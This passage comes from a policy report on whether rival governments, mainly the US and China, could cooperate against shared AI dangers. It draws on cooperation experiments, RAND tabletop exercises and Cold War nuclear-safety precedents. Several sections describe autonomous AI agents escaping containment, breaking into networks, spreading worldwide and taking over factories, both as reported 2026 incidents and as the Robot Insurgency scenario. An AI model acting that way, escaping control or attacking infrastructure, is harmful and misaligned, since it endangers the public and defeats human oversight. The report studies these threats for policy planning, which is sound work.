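The results changed at the predicted level of uncertainty. With a threshold between 145 and 155, the six groups that were not completely safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Of the 30 groups that faced wider ranges, only one had any chance of avoiding it, at 7 per cent. Players also announced what they intended to buy before buying it, and fewer kept their word as the threshold became less certain.

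This is bad news for cooperation on AI, because nobody knows where the threshold is. No developer can tell a government how much more capable agents can become than those that broke into Hugging Face before nobody can contain them. The students knew the range the threshold fell in and that every number in it was equally likely. Governments don't know even those odds, and experiments suggest that cooperation suffers especially when players lack them.

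Under the same formula, people can tolerate more uncertainty when they stand to lose more. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation would have remained possible with a range of up to 100 chips, such as a threshold known only to lie between 100 and 200. Governments that take the possibility of human extinction seriously could therefore have good reason to hold back without knowing exactly where the danger begins. Each would still need to believe that its rival took the possibility seriously too.

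#### Warnings and promises

Researchers may learn more about the threshold as AI systems approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether learning more about a threshold late in a game could still help groups cooperate. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played in groups of six under rules close to those of the 2008 experiment, with $40 each and ten rounds of payments. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range was $84 to $156, and others that it was $108 to $132.

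If the target had turned out to be $120, its average value, 90 per cent of the groups that knew it from the start would have reached it. So would 70 per cent of the groups that received the precise warning, 40 per cent of those that received the vague one and 30 per cent of those that received none. With ten groups of each kind, even the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance, although groups that received the precise warning clearly paid more in the second half of the game than groups that received none. Still, only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

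The break-ins of 2026 resemble the vague warning, since they revealed a danger but did little to show how capable an agent must be to stay free. They may still have been useful, because in earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, people cooperated more when they knew that a dangerous threshold existed somewhere than when there was none.

Talking can also help groups cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes a game in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Even culturally mixed groups did better when they could do this, though committed free riders ignored these messages.

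Another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe more closely resembles the unequal positions of the United States and China. For the first three rounds, software made three of the six players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, which left half the group richer. The rich players then kept paying much less than the poor ones. But when players could announce their intentions, groups avoided disaster far more often, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. A comparable offer in AI would have to come from the leading country, which has the most to give up.

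Some differences between governments and students risking a few euros make the experiments too optimistic. In the 2008 game and the Australian one, players saw what everyone had paid after each round, while a government can hardly see whether its rival has slowed down a secret project. No player became more powerful when another paid, but a state that holds back may give its rival a military lead. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came a little closer to international politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. As the title indicates, extortionate strategies did best, which means paying little and leaving others to make up the difference.

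Governments also have advantages that the students lacked, including months of preparation, expert advice and the power to write penalties into a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such penalties wherever fear of the threshold isn't enough, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### Does a common enemy unite people?

Researchers in many disciplines have proposed that people cooperate more when they face a common enemy. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews this literature and defines the enemy broadly, as nature, an individual or another group. One explanation is that a threat makes each person's contribution more critical, because the group is more likely to fail without it. Other explanations rely on loyalty within a group that competes with another group, the advantages of joining forces against one opponent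 in a contest, or the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. An AI agent that attacks indiscriminately fits the first explanation best. The last two describe 1941 and 1972 better, because they require an opponent that can be weakened or isolated.

Even in theory, a common enemy does not always encourage cooperation. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which the effect depends on how much the defenders need each other. Two villages that share a dyke need each other heavily, because both flood if either neglects its half. They need each other less if each has its own wall, since one can then stay safe while the other floods. In the model, a worse threat encourages cooperation when the defenders depend little on each other, but can discourage it when they depend on each other heavily and cooperating takes little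 effort. If the threat itself changes in response to the defenders, a worse threat encourages cooperation only where they depend on each other least.

Software repairs are more like separate walls, because a hospital that fixes its systems is safer whether or not hospitals abroad do the same. Containing frontier models is more like the dyke, since a dangerous agent could escape from either country. By this reasoning, rivals facing a common AI threat should cooperate more easily on defence than on restraint. But the model comes from evolutionary biology, and nobody has tested it on governments.

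It may also matter whether the threat can choose its victims. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) compares an intelligent attacker with a natural hazard. If the defenders act visibly before the attacker does, anyone who has not prepared becomes the obvious target, and under some conditions this makes joint defence more likely. A capable AI agent looking for weak networks could put similar pressure on governments. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) presents a related model in which the enemy attacks the links between players. This can strengthen their incentive to build an efficient network, but it can also make the network fall apart. Connections between national cyber-defence teams would be an attractive target for such an enemy.

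### Who attacked Los Angeles?

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put people with relevant experience into a simulated AI crisis. In a typical session, 10 to 16 participants spend two hours playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the future, learn how it has developed, and advise the president again.

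Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the scenario most relevant to an alliance, Robot Insurgency, four times starting in the spring of 2025, and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

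Players in all four sessions tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would need to respond forcefully and prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. They also recognised that they couldn't do all of this at once. A government moving forces towards Taiwan will find it hard to ask Beijing for help with its networks.

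In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents, rather than a state, had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew what they wanted. All four groups now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also wished that the United States had set up a back channel to Beijing in advance, so that both sides would already understand the danger and could coordinate a response.

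The players still did not come to trust it. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy defending itself. They wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. Even if no state ordered an attack, a state's carelessness may have allowed it, and Washington might find it harder to forgive an agent's escape from a Chinese laboratory than from one in California.

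Attribution was also easier in the exercise than it might be in reality, because the organisers told the players the answer after a week. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. A government that discovered its own laboratory's agents in a rival's power grid would have reason to hesitate before admitting it, and the rival would have reason to doubt its explanation. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks made players more inclined to act aggressively, which is dangerous while the culprit is unknown.

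Some of the players' advice avoided this problem because it made sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. None of this requires China's help, but telling Beijing about it might stop Chinese officials from mistaking it for preparation for war.

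Other proposals would need much closer coordination. After learning about the agents, all four groups wanted to counterattack, and they considered options ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The agents were everywhere, so some targets could be in China, and an uninvited American strike on them would look like an attack on China. Players in one session noticed that the agents had probably also compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A hotline that runs over ordinary networks could therefore fail during the crisis or carry messages that neither government had sent.

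### The same officials before and after a disaster

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND scenario in which a rivalry has not yet produced a disaster. The participants, again playing the president's advisers, learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend 200 billion dollars on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

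This time the players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

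In Robot Insurgency, an attack by rogue agents led every group to support cooperating with China, while players in Two Moonshots, who faced only the prospect of danger, were divided. This fits the idea that rivals cooperate once they fear something else more than each other. The evidence is weak, though, because the scenarios differed in many other ways, and Predd and colleagues give the reasons for the split but not the number of players on each side. If the pattern holds outside the exercises, rivals may become willing to cooperate only after rogue agents have spread. Players in Robot Insurgency thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

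RAND has also simulated a biological crisis, in ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and asked for more intelligence and counterintelligence.

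Here the pandemic was a shared danger, but the states seeking similar weapons were potential enemies. Knowing the release was an accident would not settle whether to help a government that was building its own weapon. The main recommendations concerned American preparedness rather than joint action with China. Disease surveillance could serve both, since information that helps one country detect an outbreak can also warn others.

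European officials faced a related choice about whom to warn in table-top exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the officials' own government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A similar conflict of interest could delay a warning to other countries.

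In all three countries, the officials discussed whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They also found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, and wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly. The American players who asked for a back channel to China reached a similar conclusion in exercises that used different scenarios.

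None of these players had to answer to voters, protect secrets from a real rival or live with the results of a mistaken attack, so someone who recommends calling Beijing in a two-hour exercise might be more cautious in office. The four runs of Robot Insurgency also included many analysts who already worked on AI and fewer officials, so the players were not a representative sample of any government. Smith and colleagues present their findings as an initial view of the issues policymakers might face.

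For a study of alliances, the most serious gap is that the RAND scenarios put players on only one side. The players in Robot Insurgency could decide to cooperate with China, but nobody playing a Chinese leader had to decide whether to believe them. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research centre, did include an opponent. Members of two congressional committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. An agent built from a record of attacks may be a useful opponent in a cyber conflict, but it is a poor guide to how Chinese officials would answer an American call for help. Those officials would have to judge whether agents from an American laboratory had really escaped or whether Washington was using an accident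 as cover. Only an exercise with Chinese players could begin to show how they would decide.

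## What did the Cold War rivals share to prevent nuclear accidents?

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades on the similar problem of how to convince a rival that an accident was really an accident. If a warhead had exploded by mistake, or an officer had fired a missile without orders, the other side might have taken it for the start of a war. The two governments set up a hotline and agreed on rules for their navies, and the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Neither promised to defend the other against this danger. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States went much further and paid to dismantle many of its former enemy's weapons.

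### The hotline

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. During the crisis that followed, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct link to the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, who suggested it to American officials in 1958. Kennedy and Khrushchev both showed interest, but negotiations stalled until the crisis showed how dangerous slow communication could be.

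The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which they signed in Geneva on 20 June. Each government had to keep its end of the link working and promptly deliver the other leader's messages to its own leader. Neither had to send a warning or answer one. They chose a teletype, which prints typed messages, because a telephone might have encouraged hasty or badly translated remarks.

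An annex set out how two governments that spied on each other could share a communications system. Each gave the other four sets of teletype equipment in its own language. Moscow bought its coding machines from the United States, and each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it would send. The machines were a commercial Norwegian model, so neither side had to reveal its secret ciphers. Both sides also gained about equally from the link, so under Grieco's formula there was no gap in gains to worry about.

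The leaders first used the hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Moscow wouldn't mistake them for a force attacking Egypt. Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptians.

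Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson made no threat in his replies, and the war ended that day. But the speed of the exchange had a drawback. A Soviet intelligence officer was due to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, and by the time they met, the American's answer could no longer affect events. Neither side had used the line in the three weeks before the war either, when it might have done the most good.

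*Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, is more favourable and credits the hotline with preventing a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in 1967. Both judgements can be right. Leaders could use the hotline effectively to explain a sudden event, but it was poorly suited to settling a dispute, and they could use it to frighten as well as to reassure.

#### Six prepared warnings

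Later, in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

A 1976 protocol made these notifications faster. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a declassified paper, describes the six short codes the two sides agreed on, each standing for a full text that both already had. The Pentagon estimated that it could send Moscow an emergency message of two or three sentences within five minutes of the president's approval. Longer, less urgent messages took somewhat longer to send, and translating an incoming message usually took about ten minutes.

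| Code | What the sender is reporting |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on its missile warning systems |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with its warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear warhead, which may cross the border |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident that it has detected and wants the other side to clarify |
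| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident that might make its own actions look hostile |

A government that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. For the other three codes, it could decide what was necessary.

The protocol could not force either side to report honestly. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly signaled incoming American missiles, the situation that code 222 describes. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Moscow is not known to have told Washington, and the public heard about it only in the 1990s.

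The agreement covered nuclear weapons but not power stations. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted the accident only after a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a separate convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into one another, and aircraft flew dangerously close to the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. William Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each because they kept the talks practical and out of politics.

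The agreement, as FAS summarises it, required commanders to stay out of the other navy's formations and barred them from simulating attacks on its ships, launching objects towards them or shining lights at their bridges. Ships spying on the other side had to keep a safe distance. Each side gave three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises, passed complaints through naval attachés and met the other every year to review incidents. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

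The annual meetings survived a serious political crisis. A few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times in April 1980 around the USS *Harlan County*. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American officials considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was where the United States could seek redress, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim a breach. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

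John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was not a neutral judge of his own navy's agreement, and yearly counts would be stronger evidence. But he had also given a convincing reason for the decline. When one side noticed a pattern of harassment, it raised the matter at the next review, and the practice stopped. Both navies operated around the world, so a captain who tolerated reckless behaviour could expect his own ships to suffer it. Other governments evidently saw some value in such rules, since the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed similar agreements.

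The rules did not shrink either fleet or stop the two fleets from following each other. They also did little about submerged submarines, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993. Dangerous flying continued too. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over an American destroyer in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against copying the US-Soviet agreement for China because international collision rules now exist, China has broken promises in the South China Sea, and the Soviet navy, unlike China's, operated worldwide. The last point has weakened as China's navy has expanded, but the one about broken promises is harder to answer. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but in February 2023, after American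 forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Paying to dismantle a rival's weapons

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev during a failed coup, and for about three days it was unclear who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. By the end of the year, the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. American officials worried that unpaid guards might sell bomb material, or that weapons scientists might work for anyone who offered them a salary. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on the problem.

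Under a 1992 agreement with Russia, the United States supplied money, equipment and training. Russia had to use them only for agreed purposes, let American officials check this, and protect American contractors from lawsuits. Congress voted on the money each year, so even this programme did not bind the United States to keep helping.

By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia. Over about two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy some 900 intercontinental missiles. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Russia was retiring old weapons under arms control treaties and could not afford to maintain them. The clearest successes were in securing loose nuclear material. In 1994, for example, American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly guarded site in Kazakhstan to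 Tennessee.

Russia kept thousands of warheads, continued to modernise its missiles and never opened its military biological laboratories to the Americans. In 2012, it announced that it would not renew the agreement, partly because it disliked the liability and inspection terms. A narrower arrangement followed in 2013. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia ended most of the remaining work on securing nuclear material, although thieves and terrorists still wanted it.

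### The lock and the secret behind it

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. Early versions used four-digit codes, and later ones disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The best designs place the lock so deep inside the warhead that a thief who tried to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon.

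The United States developed these locks because it worried about its own weapons in Europe. Around 1960, Americans inspecting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

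American officials then wanted Moscow to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have hit the United States or its allies. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Washington disclosed that the locks existed, their purpose and roughly how they worked, but did not hand over devices, circuit diagrams or details of how the lock fitted into a warhead. Those details could have helped the Soviet Union bypass the lock on a captured American weapon, and might have revealed how the weapon itself worked.

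The general idea was still useful, because Soviet engineers could design their own version. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want them. They had already worried about unauthorised use, and the Cuban missile crisis made them more determined to keep strict central control. *Warsaw Pact*, a study of the Soviet alliance's nuclear operations, recounts that Fidel Castro urged Moscow during the crisis to launch a nuclear strike if American forces invaded the island.

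### Why some countries got help and others did not

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States has refused to help some nuclear states prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. If such an explosion anywhere endangers everyone, states that know how to prevent one should want to tell the others. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, held this view: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this."

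Explanations for why a country withholds nuclear safety help usually focus on its motives. Its leaders may not want to appear to approve of another state's nuclear weapons, or may fear that a government with safer weapons will handle them more boldly, for example by keeping more of them ready to fire. Ding accepts that these concerns matter but argues that the technology matters too. Experts can share a simple safety device by describing it, but sharing a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down and is passed on by working together. The experts must therefore talk at length about equipment closely tied to their countries' greatest secrets, and each must trust the other not to pry. Ding thinks only sustained technical cooperation can build that trust.

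He tests this argument with interviews and archives from four cases. The simple case is the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963. The early locks were basic enough that a description was useful, so the United States could share the idea during one of the most hostile periods of the Cold War.

The technology was more complex when China sought help in the 1990s, and the United States withheld it, although American and Chinese scientists had some contact. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries' cooperation grew out of the political opening of the 1970s, and that China was a latecomer "eager to learn" in fields where the United States led. In the mid-1990s, weapons laboratories in both countries began exchanges on subjects such as protecting nuclear material. The exchanges had not yet covered warhead locks when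 American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage ended them in 1999.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 the United States began to worry about who might seize them. It still withheld its more advanced locks in the period that Ding studies, up to 2003. Lawyers also saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an obstacle, because it forbids helping states outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials, for their part, feared an American lock might hide a switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. The United States did pay for things that revealed less, such as fences, detectors and training.

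Russia received help with complex technologies between 1994 and 2007. Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories had begun visiting each other in 1992, and their scientists worked together on many smaller projects. A 1994 agreement then allowed them to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. The Russian case is the strongest for Ding's argument because the subject was as sensitive as in the Chinese case, but the scientists had worked together for much longer.

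Politics changed along with the technical contacts, which weakens the argument. Russia in 1994 was a weakened former enemy that wanted American money, whereas many in Washington saw China as a future rival. Friendly governments let their scientists meet, so the scientists' trust may have been partly a result of political will. Four cases are too few to completely separate the effects of trust and political will. The Soviet case is harder to explain by friendship, though, and supports the narrower claim that even bitter enemies can share a safety idea if describing it is enough.

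### What carries over to AI?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the locks as a precedent and suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. It also warns that help with safety could advance China's AI. Three differences between warheads and AI models increase that risk and limit what the older arrangements could achieve.

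Governments own their nuclear weapons and can order their scientists to meet a rival's. Most frontier models belong to private companies, so leaders can't use a hotline to discuss a break-in until the company responsible has noticed and reported it, which took nearly three months in the Medicare case. One advantage of private ownership is that companies can publish safety research without negotiating a treaty, but they must also consider their competitors and trade secrets.

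Warheads and missiles are also objects that people can count. American officials could watch a crew cut up a Russian missile and know that it was gone, but a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. A stolen warhead still contains its permissive action link. The most obvious AI equivalent of that lock is a model's safeguards, which a thief with a copy of the weights can try to remove.

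The third difference is that safety can be harder to separate from power in AI than in nuclear weapons. A lock may make a government more confident about deploying a bomb, but it does not make the bomb more destructive. Some AI safety methods, however, improve the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular products like ChatGPT. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to discuss incident reporting or risk management procedures instead of technical matters.

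Ding's distinction is useful for AI, although his cases are nuclear. A rule such as "check that a test environment has no route to the internet" resembles the simple lock. A rival can use it after reading one sentence, so hostile countries could share it now. A method for detecting deception inside a particular model may need access to that model and help from people who know it well, so sharing it probably requires years of contact. AI know-how spreads more easily than warhead know-how, through published papers, open models and researchers who change employers. That makes tacit knowledge a smaller obstacle, but it also gives governments less control over what else their experts reveal.

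The six prepared warnings may be the easiest part to copy. Governments could agree on codes for a stolen model, an escaped agent or an attack of unknown origin, but deciding when to send a warning would be harder. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognize, but an agent's break-in can look like the ordinary hacking that both countries do to each other all the time. Reporting every intrusion would be too burdensome, and governments could easily evade a vague duty to report only "serious" ones.

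### A shared threat, or fear of each other?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline and agreed on the naval rules mainly because they feared each other. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a first step to reduce the risk of war with the Soviet Union "by accident or miscalculation". An accident at sea or a false alarm was dangerous chiefly because the rival might respond with force. Such measures suit AI incidents that one government might mistake for an attack by the other. They are less suited to an escaped agent that damages both countries' hospitals, since denying responsibility would prevent retaliation but not repair the damage.

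The locks on nuclear weapons come closer to addressing a shared threat, because the person they stop could be a terrorist, a rebellious officer or an ally's soldier. The Nunn-Lugar program comes closest. Stolen uranium could have been used in a bomb against Moscow as easily as against New York, and the United States helped Russia prevent that. But this happened after the rivalry had largely ended, when the United States was paying and Russia was too poor to refuse. Moscow withdrew once it could afford to and relations had soured. The Cold War is therefore good evidence that hostile powers can warn each other and exchange simple safety ideas, but it gives little reason to expect that they will send each other help.

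Relations between the United States and China have followed a similar pattern since the refusals of the 1990s. In 2011, the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016 and teaches people to guard nuclear material and catch smugglers. Thorpe, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded, writes that official contact on nuclear security has since lapsed and that such a project would be extremely difficult today. The two presidents did agree in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but experts meeting unofficially have taken over the discussions on nuclear security. They met at the Beijing centre in July 2026 and discussed, among other things, the danger that AI-driven cyberattacks could damage critical systems. These experts can compare methods and maintain contacts, but they cannot commit either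 government to send a warning.

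## What has cooperation on cyberattacks, software failure and disease shown?

Software faults, hackers and viruses are more like the shared AI threat than nuclear weapons are. They cross borders without a government's orders and can go unnoticed for months, whereas governments own nuclear weapons and nobody could overlook an explosion. What people learn in fighting these threats can often help attackers too. Rivals have still cooperated against all three, although in most of these cases at least one rival cheated or hid something.

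### Side by side for the millennium bug

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that the machines would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. American and Russian officials worried that this fault, known as Y2K, might cause the satellites and radars that warn of an attack to go blank or report missiles that did not exist, though they didn't expect it to launch a missile. After a warning, leaders would have had 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) recalls that Russian radar operators had already made such a mistake in 1995, when they mistook a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights for an American Trident missile.

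In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to create a permanent centre in Russia where officers from both countries would share warning data. It could not open before 2000, so the United States proposed a temporary one in Colorado Springs, which Russia had accepted by February 1999. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999) reports that the Pentagon then thought Russia might contribute data from its own warning systems.

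NATO began bombing Yugoslavia the next month, and Russia left the talks in protest. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000), Russia returned in late summer only after considerable American prodding. On 13 September, the two defence ministers signed a statement establishing the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. Energy Daily reported that the Russian minister, Igor Sergeyev, told his American counterpart the Kosovo dispute had thrown relations "way back".

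The joint missile center project survived the Kosovo war on a smaller scale. Russia had dropped an earlier proposal to place American officers in Moscow as well, and it wouldn't supply electronic data from its own satellites and radars. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, an American official explained that the Russians didn't want to reveal their system's strengths and weaknesses.

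Nineteen Russian officers went to Colorado to watch for missile launches alongside Americans. Each crew had three Russians, three Americans and two American translators. The command that tracks missiles for the United States and Canada processed its data before showing it to the crews, so that the Russians never saw the raw signals. If a missile that could fly at least 500 kilometres took off, the crew would tell Moscow over a secure telephone line the time of launch, the starting point, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster and the number of missiles. The crews saw no unexpected launches, but they did see Russian forces fire three missiles at Chechnya, whose range was below the 500-kilometre limit.

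The Americans had designed the centre on the assumption that Russia would not admit to a fault, so they put Russian officers in front of American screens, where they could check a suspicious signal without admitting a problem. When reporters asked the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, whether Russia would have reported a blank screen, he said "they probably wouldn't", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). Hamre compared their reluctance to his own. On New Year's Eve, a Y2K fault had stopped an American ground station from processing reconnaissance satellite data for several hours, and he disclosed it only the next day, when a backup was working. Days later, he still didn't know whether Russia's warning system had failed.

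No false alarm is known to have occurred, so the centre never had to prevent a mistake. It shows that a state can give a rival useful information without demanding the same in return. Officials hoped it would be a prototype for a permanent centre, and the two presidents signed a *Memorandum of Agreement* (The White House, 2000) to build one in Moscow. Fox News reported that the plan then stalled because Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on its equipment and accept liability for the construction work. The permanent centre never opened. A fixed date had brought Russia back after Kosovo, and once that date had passed, neither government was in a hurry to settle the dispute.

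### The promise not to steal for profit

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking was more ambitious, because China had to stop doing something that benefited it. It followed more than a year of growing American pressure. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit that September, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals.

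On 25 September, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking if the aim was to give companies a competitive advantage. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) lists the other terms. Each side would respond promptly to the other's requests for information or help with malicious cyber activity, and would cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime, collect evidence and reduce attacks from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of responses, and a hotline would be used to resolve problems with requests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same terms, so the governments at least agreed on what they had promised. The promise to answer requests was closer to a duty to help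 than the nuclear hotline was, but it applied only as far as each country's laws allowed.

The agreement did not cover spying for national security. Earlier that year, the American government had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. The new promise would not have forbidden that. Washington had long considered such spying normal but commercial theft unacceptable. Obama repeated at the announcement that his government did not hack for commercial gain (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), so by his account the promise did not require the United States to change anything. China gave up more and, in return, avoided sanctions for the time being.

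#### Why did the intrusions fall?

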